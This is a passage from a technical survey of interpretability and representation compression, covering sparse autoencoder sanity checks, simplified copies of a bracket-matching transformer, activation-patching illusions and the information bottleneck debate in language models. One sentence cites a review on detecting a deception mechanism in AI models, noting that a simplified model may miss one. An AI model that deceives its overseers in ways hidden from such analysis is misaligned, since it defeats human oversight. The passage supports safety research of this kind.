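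Treating all readouts equally doesn't change which directions are worth keeping if the only limit is on the number of directions. The loss from dropping a direction with variance v is then (v / (v + λ))² instead of v. For the four-number device in the section on PCA, whose principal components have variances of 9, 4, 1 and 0.25, the losses with λ = 1 are 0.81, 0.64, 0.25 and 0.04. The differences are smaller, but x₄ is still dropped first, even if it determines a label. It would be kept over x₃ only if someone decided that its readouts mattered more, as the information bottleneck also requires, and gave them more than 6.25 times as much weight.

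The main test used GPT-2, with three pairs of SAEs trained on 100 million tokens each. In every pair, the new SAE and the ordinary one had the same starting values and training data. The new SAEs reduced the disagreement between readouts by 10.6% to 11.4% and had slightly lower reconstruction error. They did better by a clear margin on 67% to 69% of the random readouts tested, while the ordinary SAEs did better on about 9% to 10%.

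The new SAEs improved readouts but did not always preserve the model's behaviour better. On ordinary text, they changed the model's output slightly less than standard SAEs did, but accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower on a test where the model must work out which of two people a sentence refers to. In a separate experiment with Pythia-160M, the new objective also made it very slightly harder to detect known concepts from five dictionary entries. Deshpande therefore treats readouts, model behaviour and concept detection as separate things to measure.

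### SAEs built on random directions

Even a good reconstruction may come from the wrong dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations with 100 coordinates from 3,200 known features, with an average of 20 active in each activation. Some features were much more common than others. They gave each SAE exactly 3,200 dictionary entries and the right level of sparsity. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

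For real activations, whose true features are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions that had little or no chance to learn the right directions. One version kept every dictionary entry fixed at its random starting direction. A "soft-frozen" version let the entries move, but only while their cosine similarity to the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. In both cases, training could still adjust the encoder, which decides when each entry is active. The table gives results for one layer of Gemma-2-2B:

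| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen | Fixed random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Concept detection from one entry | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 |

Guessing would score 0.5 on concept detection. The editing test might involve changing the country a model associates with Paris without changing the language it associates with the city. On AutoInterp, the test of entry descriptions from the previous section, the fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88.

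The concept detection test picks the best match from a dictionary of 73,728 entries. Even if the entries are random directions, some are likely to match a given concept by chance, which raises the random baseline's score. The difference between a trained SAE's score and the baseline's is therefore more informative than the trained SAE's score alone.

However, across the layers and models tested, the fully trained SAEs still did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for concept detection and 20 of 30 for editing. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of the evaluations, not a rejection of SAEs.

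The soft-frozen entries are also less random than their name suggests. An entry with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction at right angles, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 to any particular feature, so an entry can turn a long way towards a real feature while staying within the 0.8 limit. A stricter limit of 0.95 reduces the possible similarity to 0.31. With that limit, explained variance fell to 0.69 and the editing score to 0.68, so some of the soft-frozen SAE's success probably came from learning.

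### Using an incomplete dictionary

An SAE can still be useful for a narrower purpose. Shi and colleagues conclude that features recovered by SAEs and similar methods can support detection and intervention in particular settings, despite their documented failures. Someone who wants to detect one concept needs only a few suitable entries and can check them on labelled examples. The source of the directions may not matter much. In the Gemma experiment, detectors that used five entries were right 85% of the time with a trained dictionary and 80% with fixed random directions.

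An intervention is similarly easy to check, because a researcher can see whether the model's behaviour changes. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* describes an experiment that changed just five dictionary entries to try to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are". The new values came from a sentence whose subject was singular instead of plural, or the reverse. An attempt counted as a success only if these values switched the preference and values from a sentence in which only some other noun had changed did not. In Gemma-2-2B, 64% to 65% of attempts succeeded, although the SAE had left part of the activations unexplained.

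The same procedure never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B when the researchers chose entries from the ordinary importance ranking. After they excluded entries that pointed partly along the dominant component, it worked in 9%, 32% and 4% of cases, respectively. SAEs may therefore give good control over one model but almost none over another.

An incomplete dictionary is least reliable for showing that a model lacks a concept. In a 2024 study that O'Neill and colleagues cite, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but an SAE with 34 million entries had features for only about 60% of them.

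## Simplified copies of a transformer that matches brackets

Running a language model on an SAE's reconstructions creates a simplified copy, meaning a network with some of its representations replaced by compressed versions. A copy that matches the original's behavior on ordinary text might also predict what the original will do in situations nobody has tried. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, use "accuracy" for the first kind of success and "fruitfulness" for the second. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether accurate copies are also fruitful, mainly on a task where every answer is clearly right or wrong.

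### The bracket language

The task is to close brackets in the right order. After ( [ ] { } only the round bracket can be closed, because the others already are. Correctly matched sequences form what is called a Dyck language. This one had 20 types of bracket and a maximum nesting depth of 10. The depth at any position is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones, so the depths in the example are 1, 2, 1, 2 and 1. The bracket to close is always the most recent opening bracket at the current depth, which here is the first one.

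Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 sentences of this language. The representations had 32 coordinates, the smallest width they tried that consistently gave over 99% accuracy on fresh sentences. They scored the models on closing brackets at least 10 positions away from their partners, using several test sets of 20,000 sentences:

- **Seen structure:** new sentences whose pattern of opening and closing brackets occurs in the training set with other bracket types, as [ ] and { } share a pattern.
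- **Unseen structure:** sentences whose pattern does not occur in the training set, divided into those of up to 32 brackets and longer ones.
- **Unseen depth:** sentences with deeper nesting, up to 20 levels.

The trained models were perfect on seen structures, almost perfect on unseen ones and about 75% accurate on unseen depths.

### Three ways to simplify attention

Transformers move information between positions by attention. Each position has three vectors: a query, a key and a value. An attention head takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key of each position up to that point, and converts the results into weights that add up to 1. It then multiplies each value by its weight and outputs the sum.

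Each layer of the bracket models had one attention head. Plots of the leading singular vectors suggested that the first layer calculates the nesting depth and the second uses it to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. In the second layer, the direction of the keys and queries depended on depth, and their length depended on position. This method closely resembles an algorithm that other researchers had designed by hand for the same task, so an analyst could reasonably have ended the analysis there.

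Friedman and colleagues built copies of the models with a simplified second attention layer. For the first kind of copy, they collected keys and queries from 1,000 training sentences, computed their SVD, and projected every key and query onto the leading singular vectors. For the second, they grouped the keys and queries into clusters and replaced each vector with the centre of its cluster. For the third, they used one-hot attention, which puts all the weight on the position with the highest score and requires no data.

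### Too pessimistic and too optimistic

With only four of the 32 dimensions, the SVD copy matched nearly all of the original's predictions on seen structures. On unseen structures, the original was still almost perfect, but the copy's predictions differed considerably from it. Copies made by clustering had the same problem. Anyone who relied on these copies would have underestimated how well the model generalises.

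The copy with one-hot attention closely matched the original on every test set except unseen depth, where it did slightly better. The improvement was largest at the greatest depths and in cases where the original gave the correct bracket the most weight but still answered wrongly. Suppose the original gives a weight of 0.4 to the correct round bracket and 0.3 to each of two square ones. The square brackets have more weight in total, so the original may choose the wrong type, while the one-hot copy uses only the round bracket. Someone judging the original by this copy would have overestimated how well it handles unseen depths.

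The SVD copy failed even on typical new sentences from the training distribution, so unfamiliar data does not fully explain its result on unseen structures. Friedman and colleagues also drew a test set from the same distribution as the training sentences, and the results were nearly identical to those for long sentences with unseen structures. Almost any long sentence has a new structure, because there are only 42 ways to nest five pairs of brackets but about 9.7 million ways to nest fifteen. The copy's near-perfect score came from an unusually easy test, the seen-structure set, which contains only short sentences with at most 30 brackets.

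Nesting deeper than any seen in training is a better test of a change in distribution. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to study AI models, recommends changes that preserve the proposed mechanism and break competing shortcuts. Deeper nesting does this because the rule for matching brackets stays the same while the number of depths to distinguish grows.

### Errors two levels away

An SVD copy with eight dimensions made many of the same mistakes as the original at familiar depths. When either network chose the wrong bracket, it was usually two levels too deep or too shallow. Beyond depth 10, their errors were less alike, and at depths 11 and 12 the original was often right where the copy was wrong.

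The plots suggest why the copies made errors of two levels. One of the leading singular vectors separates odd depths from even ones, which helps identify the correct bracket because it is always at the same depth as the current position. The copies preserved this distinction well but lost some of the finer differences between depths.

For example, suppose the keys and queries at depths 1, 2 and 3 are (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (−1, 1). In sentences no deeper than 2, the second coordinate is always zero, so SVD can drop it without loss. For a query at depth 3, the original network gives a depth-3 key a score of 2 and a depth-1 key a score of 1. The copy gives both a score of 1, so it cannot distinguish the right bracket from one two levels away.

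Fitting the SVD to deeper sentences as well would solve the problem in this example. Friedman and colleagues expect it might help with the real models too, but warn that it may not be enough. SVD can still drop features that account for little of the variance, like the nonlinear one Lampinen and colleagues described, and unfamiliar inputs may depend on those features.

The method also minimises error in the keys and queries themselves, although attention depends on their dot products. If the keys vary widely along a direction in which every query is zero, SVD may keep that direction even though it has no effect on the attention scores. *KQ-SVD* (2025), a method for reducing the memory that language models use, instead chooses the projection that best approximates the attention matrix. It outperformed applying SVD to the keys and queries combined, which is the procedure Friedman and colleagues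 used. Their results may therefore overstate how much a copy with four or eight dimensions has to lose.

### From Java to other programming languages

Friedman and colleagues repeated the test with four-layer transformers that predict the next character of computer code. Each layer had four attention heads with 64-dimensional keys and queries. The training data were about 200,000 Java functions with brackets nested at most three levels deep. The test sets contained new Java functions, Java with deeper nesting, and functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go. The researchers simplified one head at a time and counted how often the copy made the same prediction as the original, using only characters that the original predicted correctly.

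The copies agreed with the original more often on Java than on the other three languages. Deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference, perhaps because the surrounding code gives other clues about which bracket comes next.

The gap was small when the model had to predict spaces or Java keywords, which are often easy to guess from nearby characters, and larger when it had to predict closing brackets or words that had appeared earlier in the function. When the researchers reduced one head to 16 dimensions, agreement on repeated words fell to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages. This head appears to be part of an induction mechanism, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. For example, if a function contains the name "total", the mechanism can help complete it the next time the model reaches "tot".

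A third task, translating instructions such as "turn thrice" into a series of commands, showed that a change in the data doesn't always make a copy less faithful. There was no visible gap for new combinations with the verb "jump", which the training data used only on its own. Earlier work had found that models which pass this test represent "jump" much like other verbs, so directions fitted to those verbs should work for it too. There was a small but consistent gap for sequences longer than those in training.

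### Does a successful intervention find the model's own mechanism?

Researchers make a simplified copy by removing directions from a model's representations, to test whether the remaining ones are enough to reproduce its behavior. In activation patching, they instead run the model on one input but replace some of its activations with those from a run on another. If replacing the activations along a single direction changes the answer as expected, they may conclude that the model uses that direction to represent the difference between the inputs.

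Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that this conclusion can be an illusion. Their simplest example is a network that turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x). Its output is twice the second value plus the third, so it equals x. Suppose we run the network on 1, but replace the hidden values' component along (1, 1, 0) with the one from a run on 5. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5, so this direction seems to carry the input. Yet the first value has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero in normal use. The patch changes the output because the difference in the first value between the two runs makes the second value nonzero.

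They found a similar case in GPT-2, using sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and then break off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model normally prefers "Mary" as the next word. They used a method called distributed alignment search to train a direction in the neurons of one layer so that patching it would reverse this preference. The patch removed 46.7% of the preference on average, while patching all the neurons in that layer strengthened it by 8%. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, the patch's effect fell to 13.5%.

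Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this last check also rejects good explanations. Everyone agrees that the third value in the three-value network carries the input. But the direction (0, 0, 1) has a part that doesn't affect the output, and patching without that part gives 1.8 instead of 5, so by this check the accepted explanation would be an illusion too. Wu and colleagues think such effects reflect how networks spread information over many neurons.

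They also pointed out that the GPT-2 patch changed the model's chosen name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpreted as a failure to find anything. A second experiment, on factual recall, trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so the direction could have forced one answer without capturing a general mechanism.

The reply is convincing about the check, and Makelov and colleagues had already noted that the roles in the three-value network depend on the choice of axes. The GPT-2 result is harder to dismiss, because part of the layer had a large effect that the whole layer did not. A patch can also shift the model's preference substantially without changing its final choice. The two sides later came closer to agreeing. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, is also a co-author of the conference version (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), which adds that the effect seems strongest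 when the direction overfits a small dataset.

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) turn the comparison with the whole into a general test. They prove that when perpendicular directions together make up a state, the effects of patching each one approximately add up to the effect of patching everything. In the three-value network, they add up exactly. Patching from 5 into 1 along (1, 1, 0) raises the output by 4, patching along (1, −1, 0) lowers it by 4, and patching the third value raises it by 4. The total is 4, the same as copying all three values. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts move the output in the opposite direction.

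Tanyel and Ayvaz tested fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching along a learned direction in the final state before the output moved the answer about three times as far as replacing the entire input did. The usual training objective rewards a larger effect even after the patch has matched the effect of replacing the input. When they trained directions to match that effect instead, most of the excess disappeared across the fourteen models.

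Comparing effect sizes would not detect the suspicious direction in the three-value network, because that direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state. The test does flag the GPT-2 direction, but it also flags one that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine. That direction removed 140.7% of the preference for the right name, while the whole state removed 123.6%. An excess shows that part of the effect comes from the method, but the network may still use the direction.

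Patching can produce activations that never occur in normal use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found this across a wide range of methods. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) tries to reduce this risk by choosing nearly independent subspaces, so that a value copied into one is more likely to fit with the rest.

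### Tests on larger models

The models that Friedman and colleagues tested were very small by current standards. The best counterexample at a larger scale comes from work on saving memory. A language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to compute them again. In *KV Cache Transform Coding for Compact Storage in LLM Inference*, Staniszewski and Łańcucki (2025) studied models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They fitted PCA to these keys and values once per model, using a calibration dataset, and then used the same directions for every task. With roughly 20-fold compression, Llama 3.1 8B scored 56.9% on a set of school mathematics problems (56.8% without compression) and 60.1% on a test of general knowledge (60.5% without compression).

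So directions chosen on one dataset can work well on others. But this method can keep many more directions than a person could inspect, and it gives more bits to those with the most variance. It also leaves the first four tokens and the latest 128 uncompressed, because compressing them can ruin accuracy at high compression ratios. The scores are averages, so they could stay the same even if some individual answers changed.

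*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations vary along different main directions when the type of text changes, so a sparse dictionary fitted earlier no longer lines up with them. The researchers rotated the dictionary towards the new directions and refitted its decoder, using about 2,000 activation vectors from the new text. For a GPT-2 SAE tested on prompts designed to cause false answers, this reduced the substitution loss from 0.041 to 0.002. For Llama-3.1-8B, the loss fell only from 0.065 to 0.060.

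Misaligned directions can't be the whole explanation. In a test with a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE, rotation alone removed the misalignment completely but made the dictionary worse at identifying features that affected the model's output. The repair also needs examples of the new text, so it can't help anyone predict a model's behavior on inputs they haven't collected.

Choosing the most faithful of several explanations doesn't guarantee better predictions either. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) studied circuits, which are small sets of a model's connections that researchers propose as the mechanism for a task. Automated methods had sometimes found a better circuit, but a worse one had a higher faithfulness score. Among such pairs in one experiment, the circuit with the higher score did 11.75 percentage points worse on new examples, on average.

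This matters most when researchers use a simplified model to rule something out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, considers a case where researchers find no mechanism for deception in the simplified model. The original model could still contain one, because two networks can produce the same outputs by different computations.

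## Language-model training as lossy compression

Sparse autoencoders and simplified copies compress the representations of a trained network. Training may already have compressed them, since a network that learns to predict one thing has no obvious need for the other information in its input. Researchers have argued since 2015 about whether training does compress representations and whether this explains why networks do well on new examples. The debate began with networks of a few dozen neurons and now includes large language models.

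### A theory of two phases

In *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) treated each layer's activations as a compressed version Z of the input X. Each layer receives information only from the layer before it, so later layers can't recover what an earlier one loses. Under the information bottleneck principle, each layer would ideally discard details of the input that contain no information about the target Y and keep the rest.

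They concluded that compression is "necessary for generalization". If Z can take K different values, an estimate of I(Z;Y) from n examples can be off by on the order of K/√n. K is roughly 2 to the power of I(X;Z), so each extra bit that Z keeps about the input doubles the possible error, and it takes four times as many examples to offset this. But this is a worst-case bound, so a network could keep many more bits and still generalise well.

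The 2015 paper described where the layers of a trained network should end up. In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) claimed that the layers get there in two phases. They based this on an experiment in which they trained small networks on an artificial task with a yes-or-no answer. Each input had twelve binary values, giving 4,096 equally likely patterns, or 12 bits of information. The layers narrowed from 12 neurons to 2, and nearly all the neurons used tanh, an S-shaped function that flattens out near −1 and 1. To estimate information, the researchers divided each neuron's range into 30 bins and treated all values in a bin as the same.

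For roughly the first 350 passes through the training data, the layers gained information about the target. Over thousands of further passes, most layers lost information about the input. The researchers called these the fitting and compression phases, and attributed the second to the randomness of training. Each update uses a small random batch of examples, so once the errors are small, the updates are mostly noise. The researchers believed that this noise removes irrelevant details of the input and is largely why deep networks don't overfit.

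### What the bins measured

A network without internal randomness always gives the same activations for the same input. With a strictly increasing activation function such as tanh, almost any choice of weights also gives different inputs different activations. The exact activations therefore identify the input, so I(X;Z) stays at 12 bits in every layer throughout training. For continuous inputs, I(X;Z) is infinite. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues point out in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that any measured rise or fall must come from the binning. When they made the bins smaller, the curves approached a flat line at 12 bits.

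A single neuron shows how binning can create a compression phase. Suppose the input is −3, −1, 1 or 3 with equal probability, so it carries 2 bits of information. The neuron multiplies the input by a weight w that grows during training. The table gives the information that remains after the neuron's output is binned, with 30 bins between −1 and 1 for tanh and 100 bins between 0 and 15 for ReLU.

| Weight w | tanh outputs for inputs 1 and 3 | Information with tanh | Information with ReLU |
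|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 and 0.03 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.46 and 0.91 | 2 bits | 1.5 bits |
| 5 | 0.9999 and 1.0000 | 1 bit | 1.5 bits |

With tanh, the large weight puts the outputs for both positive inputs in the last bin, so the binned information falls even though their exact values still differ. ReLU turns both negative inputs into zero but has no upper limit, so the two positive inputs still give different outputs.

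Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, analysed a similar neuron and then repeated the 2017 experiment. Their tanh networks had a compression phase. When they switched to ReLU, information about the input only rose during training, except in the final layer, which didn't use ReLU. Larger tanh and ReLU networks trained on images of handwritten digits differed in the same way.

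Saxe and colleagues also tested whether compression depended on randomness in training by computing each update from the whole training set. The tanh networks still compressed, so the randomness wasn't necessary. Compression didn't reliably accompany generalisation either. Tanh networks trained on less data compressed while they overfitted, and some linear networks generalised well without compressing.

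*Information Bottleneck* (2021) quotes a public response that said the critique's authors "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly". A better estimate could not have settled the dispute, because the exact mutual information in a tanh network never changes.

### Compression as clustering

Goldfeld and colleagues made the question answerable by adding a little random noise to every hidden neuron, both in training and in use, so that the information is finite and can change. On handwritten digits, networks with small amounts of noise made about 50 errors, the same as without noise.

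In a noisy version of the 2017 tanh network, information about the input rose and then fell. It fell when inputs of the same class got such similar activations that the noise obscured the differences between them. The binned estimates followed the same pattern, so the original experiment had measured a real effect, the clustering of activations, which makes inputs harder to distinguish at limited precision.

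Goldfeld and colleagues also found clustering in a linear network and in a small network with leaky ReLU, which never becomes flat, so clustering doesn't require a function that flattens out. Compression isn't necessary for generalisation. When they trained the tanh network with a rule that kept its weights from growing in the same way, the compression disappeared and accuracy on new examples was 98%, compared with 97% without the rule.

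Later results were mixed. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found compression with several activation functions that don't flatten out at both ends, though the results for ReLU depended on the random starting weights. *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found no compression in standard image networks, even with tanh. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes an experiment in which ReLU networks compressed only when training also penalised large weights.

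A network can also discard irrelevant details while its total information about the input does not fall. Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network on 100 inputs, of which only 30 affected the target. The network's information about the other 70 rose at first and then fell, while its information about the relevant 30 kept increasing. The total did not fall, and there was no separate compression phase.

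### Estimating information in a language model

In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) argue that large language models go through the two phases and end up close to an optimal compression of their training data. They could not use the old method of binning each neuron because it takes too much memory and detects little in wide layers. Goldfeld and colleagues had found that even with two bins per neuron, nearly every one of 10,000 images kept its own combination of bins.

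Conklin and colleagues instead used a soft-entropy estimator:

1. Scale each token's activation vector to length 1, so that only its direction matters.
2. Choose 100 random directions as reference points, and take the dot product of the vector with each of them.
3. Divide the dot products by a small number, the temperature, and convert them into 100 shares that add up to 1. The closest reference points get the largest shares.
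4. Average the shares over all tokens, compute the entropy of the result, and divide it by log 100 to put it on a scale from 0 to 1.

This gives an entropy for one layer, and averaging over the layers gives H(Z) for the model. To estimate the information about X, the researchers repeat the fourth step for each value of X, using only the tokens with that value. They then average these entropies, weighting each by how common its value is, and subtract the result from H(Z).

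Suppose there are two reference points and two equally common tokens, "cat" and "dog". If the shares are 0.9 and 0.1 for "cat" and the reverse for "dog", the overall average is 0.5 and 0.5, which has an entropy of 1. Each token on its own has an entropy of 0.469, so the estimate is the difference, 0.531. If training moves the vectors closer together until the shares are 0.6 and 0.4, the estimate falls to 0.029, even though the exact vectors still differ.

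The temperature sets how finely the method distinguishes directions. In the 5,120 dimensions of the largest model tracked, the dot product of two random directions is typically only about 0.014, so without a temperature all the shares would be nearly equal. The calibration sets the temperature at about 0.0046. A reference point with a dot product of 0.014 then gets about 20 times the share of one at right angles to the vector.

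### Backing off to short sequences

Conklin and colleagues define X as the current token, or the last two, three or four tokens, and Y as the sequence of the same length that follows. Ideally, X would be all the text up to the current token and Y all the text after it, but nearly every long context occurs only once, so there would be no group of vectors to average. The vectors still come from a model that processes up to 512 tokens. Most estimates use 10,000 passages from C4, a large collection of web pages.

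They call I(X;Z) complexity and I(Y;Z) expressivity, and define

optimality = I(Y;Z) / I(X;Z)

With one-token sequences, optimality is high if the vectors cluster by the next token almost as strongly as by the current one.

The researchers applied this to OLMo2, a family of open models whose developers released versions saved during training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, complexity and expressivity first rose together. As the model's loss began to level off, complexity fell while expressivity held roughly steady. With longer sequences, both fell. The 32-billion-parameter model followed a similar path. The smaller model showed the same two phases on two other datasets and with 50 reference points instead of 100.

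The 1-billion-parameter model completed the first phase but did not compress in the second. It oscillated and slowly became less optimal. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs a minimum number of parameters to compress data of a given complexity.

The Pythia models complicate that explanation. The 1.4-billion-parameter model compressed, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding late in training. Both were trained on about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for the small OLMo2 model. Conklin and colleagues think the larger Pythia model was undertrained and the smaller one had less data to compress. That is plausible, but it remains a guess because they proposed it after seeing the results and had so few models to compare.

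### Do better-compressed models perform better?

Conklin and colleagues next compared 47 finished models from six families. They ranked the models by their average score on six benchmarks and correlated this ranking with each of their measures, using one-token sequences for the first three:

| Measure | Correlation with benchmark performance |
|---|---|
| Optimality | 0.52 |
| Complexity | −0.38 |
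| Expressivity | 0.08 |
| Preference information | 0.76 |

Preference information is how much information the vectors contain about whether human raters preferred or rejected an answer. The data come from Tulu, a collection of prompts with two answers each.

A correlation of 0.52 means that the two rankings share about 27% of their variance, which is notable for a measure that uses ordinary web text and no benchmark questions. However, optimality had a correlation of only 0.07 with performance at following precise instructions. Preference information predicted that performance somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.39.

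These correlations don't establish that compression improves a model. The researchers also calculated correlations adjusted for the number of parameters, but a model's age, training data and developer could still affect both its compression and its scores. Models from the same family have much in common, so the 47 models provide less evidence than 47 independent ones would. Families also split text into tokens differently, so "the current token" is not quite the same variable for all of them.

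The strongest correlation is also the least surprising, because the preferred answers in Tulu are often the more correct ones, as Conklin and colleagues note, and a model that can tell correct answers from incorrect ones should do well on tests. Training after the main phase increased preference information in the Llama models and in Gemma 3, but earlier Gemma models showed no clear pattern.

A more direct test would be to train pairs of models that differ only in how much they compress. The researchers suggest using optimality to decide when to stop training or which saved version to keep, but they have not yet tried it.

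### How close to optimal?

The claim that models are close to optimal depends on a simplified bound. Conklin and colleagues use the line where complexity equals expressivity as the limit, because a representation can't contain more information about the target than about the full input. They acknowledge that the true limit is generally lower, but their attempts to compute it stopped converging for vocabularies of more than about 50,000 tokens.

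The example of the unreliable friend from the first section shows how much lower it can be. Let X be a fair coin toss and Y the friend's report, which is wrong one time in ten. Keeping X exactly gives a complexity of 1 bit and an expressivity of 0.531 bits, so their ratio, the optimality, is 0.531. Discarding part of X can raise the optimality, but never above 0.64, so even an optimal code scores well below 1. The next word in a text is also uncertain, so a model's distance from the line doesn't show how far it is from the best possible compression.

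Backing off can also raise the ratio. Suppose the current token is always "of". Complexity is then zero, but the vectors may differ between "cup of" and "piece of" and help to predict "tea" or "cake". The information from the earlier word adds to expressivity but not to complexity, so the ratio can exceed 1 and the line is no longer a strict limit.

Longer sequences create another problem because many of them are rare. If every sequence before and after the current token occurred only once in the sample, each group would contain a single vector. Complexity and expressivity would then be equal, and optimality would be 1 whatever the model had learned. This may partly explain why longer sequences give results closer to the line. Some of the four-token estimates cross it, which Conklin and colleagues attribute partly to sparse data.

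These problems weaken the claim of optimality more than the evidence for two phases. All the saved versions of OLMo2 use the same tokens, and the researchers compared them on the same sample, so a change in the estimate reflects a change in the model. The researchers do not claim to have measured a model's true entropy, and they present their estimates as useful for comparisons on a fixed sample.

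### Do the old objections still apply?

The objection about exact values applies to language models. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that a standard transformer almost surely gives different prompts different activations, so in that sense training does not discard any information about the prompt. As in the small networks, the estimator measures clustering, so a fall in complexity means that the vectors for different tokens have become harder to distinguish by direction, at the precision that 100 reference points and the chosen temperature allow.

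The objection about tanh is weaker here. Scaling every vector to length 1 means that large activations can't simply pile up in the last bin. However, Conklin and colleagues did not compare otherwise identical models with different activation functions, so the choice of function may still affect the result. (They also describe the 2017 experiment as a study of handwritten digits, but it used those only to examine noise in training, and estimated information on artificial tasks.)

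A correlation across finished models can't overturn the earlier experiments, in which networks generalised without compressing. Those networks were tiny, and compression may matter more to generalisation in a language model, but researchers would have to vary the compression directly to show this.

### Dimension across layers and during training

Other researchers have measured the shape of the activations instead of estimating information. Intrinsic dimension describes how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. On a sheet of paper, doubling the radius takes in four times as many points, so the intrinsic dimension is 2. It stays 2 if the sheet is rolled up, whereas PCA would then find three directions.

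In *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Recanatesi, Advani and colleagues measured dimension in two image classifiers, one class of images at a time. The dimension rose in the early layers of both networks and fell in the later ones. They interpret this as a network first generating many features and then selecting those that matter for the task. Parts of the pattern were present before training, so some of it comes from the architecture. Training mostly strengthened the pattern, but in one network it raised one measure of dimension in every layer.

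They also propose a mechanism in which training adds random noise with variance σ² to the output weights, which increases the average squared error by σ² times the sum of the squared activations. A direction that the output weights ignore adds to this penalty without reducing the error, so training shrinks it. Directions that help with the task survive if they reduce the error by more than they add to the penalty.

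Flat minima are solutions where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, prove that flatness, together with the size of the weights and inputs, limits how strongly the output can respond to small changes in the input. In their experiments, which included 181 vision transformers, flatter solutions tended to compress more, meaning that their outputs responded less to such changes. Many researchers expected flatness to predict generalisation, but the evidence has been inconsistent. Chen and colleagues argue that flatness measures compression directly and generalisation only indirectly, if at all.

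Intrinsic dimension similarly rises and then falls across the layers of language models, with exceptions. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) found that it peaked at about 19 to 22 in six models whose activations have between 768 and 2,048 coordinates, then fell towards the last layer. Capturing these activations can take many more than 20 linear directions, because a curved surface can extend in more directions than its intrinsic dimension. In Salfati's test, even 64 principal components were far too few for GPT-2.

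*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) also found late compression in most of the models it examined, but in Mistral-7B the dimension rose again, from 25 at layer 25 to more than 80 in the last few layers. This expansion did not make it easier to tell from the activations whether an answer was correct, which was easiest at layer 23, before the expansion began.

The pattern also depends on the measure. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) used PCA and found that the middle layers of Llama and Gemma models show the opposite trend from those of GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia models. The most compressed layer is also not always the most useful. According to *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), representations near the narrowest point depend heavily on which words a text uses and capture its meaning poorly. They become more sensitive to meaning as they expand again.

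Those studies compare layers of a finished model, whereas the two-phase theory is about changes during training. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) tracked OLMo2 and Pythia models through training and found three phases, with the effective dimension rising in the second and falling in the third. The same phases appeared in the intermediate layers, and expansion and contraction could recur with further training. *Logic Before Language* (2026) found a broadly similar rise and fall. It also found that models trained on formal logic before ordinary text ended up with a lower effective dimension.

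These results support the general idea that models expand their representations before contracting them, but they don't confirm the details of Conklin and colleagues' account. The 2025 study found its phases even in models with fewer than a billion parameters, whereas the 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 model did not approach the bottleneck line. Both findings can be right, because a set of vectors can use fewer directions without clustering more strongly by the next token than by the current one.

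### The cost of compressing for one task

Under the information bottleneck, a network that only has to predict an input's class can discard all differences between inputs of the same class. Image classifiers can come close to doing this. By the end of training, the last-layer vectors of training examples from the same class tend to gather around a single point, an effect called neural collapse.

Pereg shows why this can be a problem for a later regression task, where the network predicts a quantity that varies within each class. If two inputs have the same vector, any decoder, however powerful, must give them the same output.

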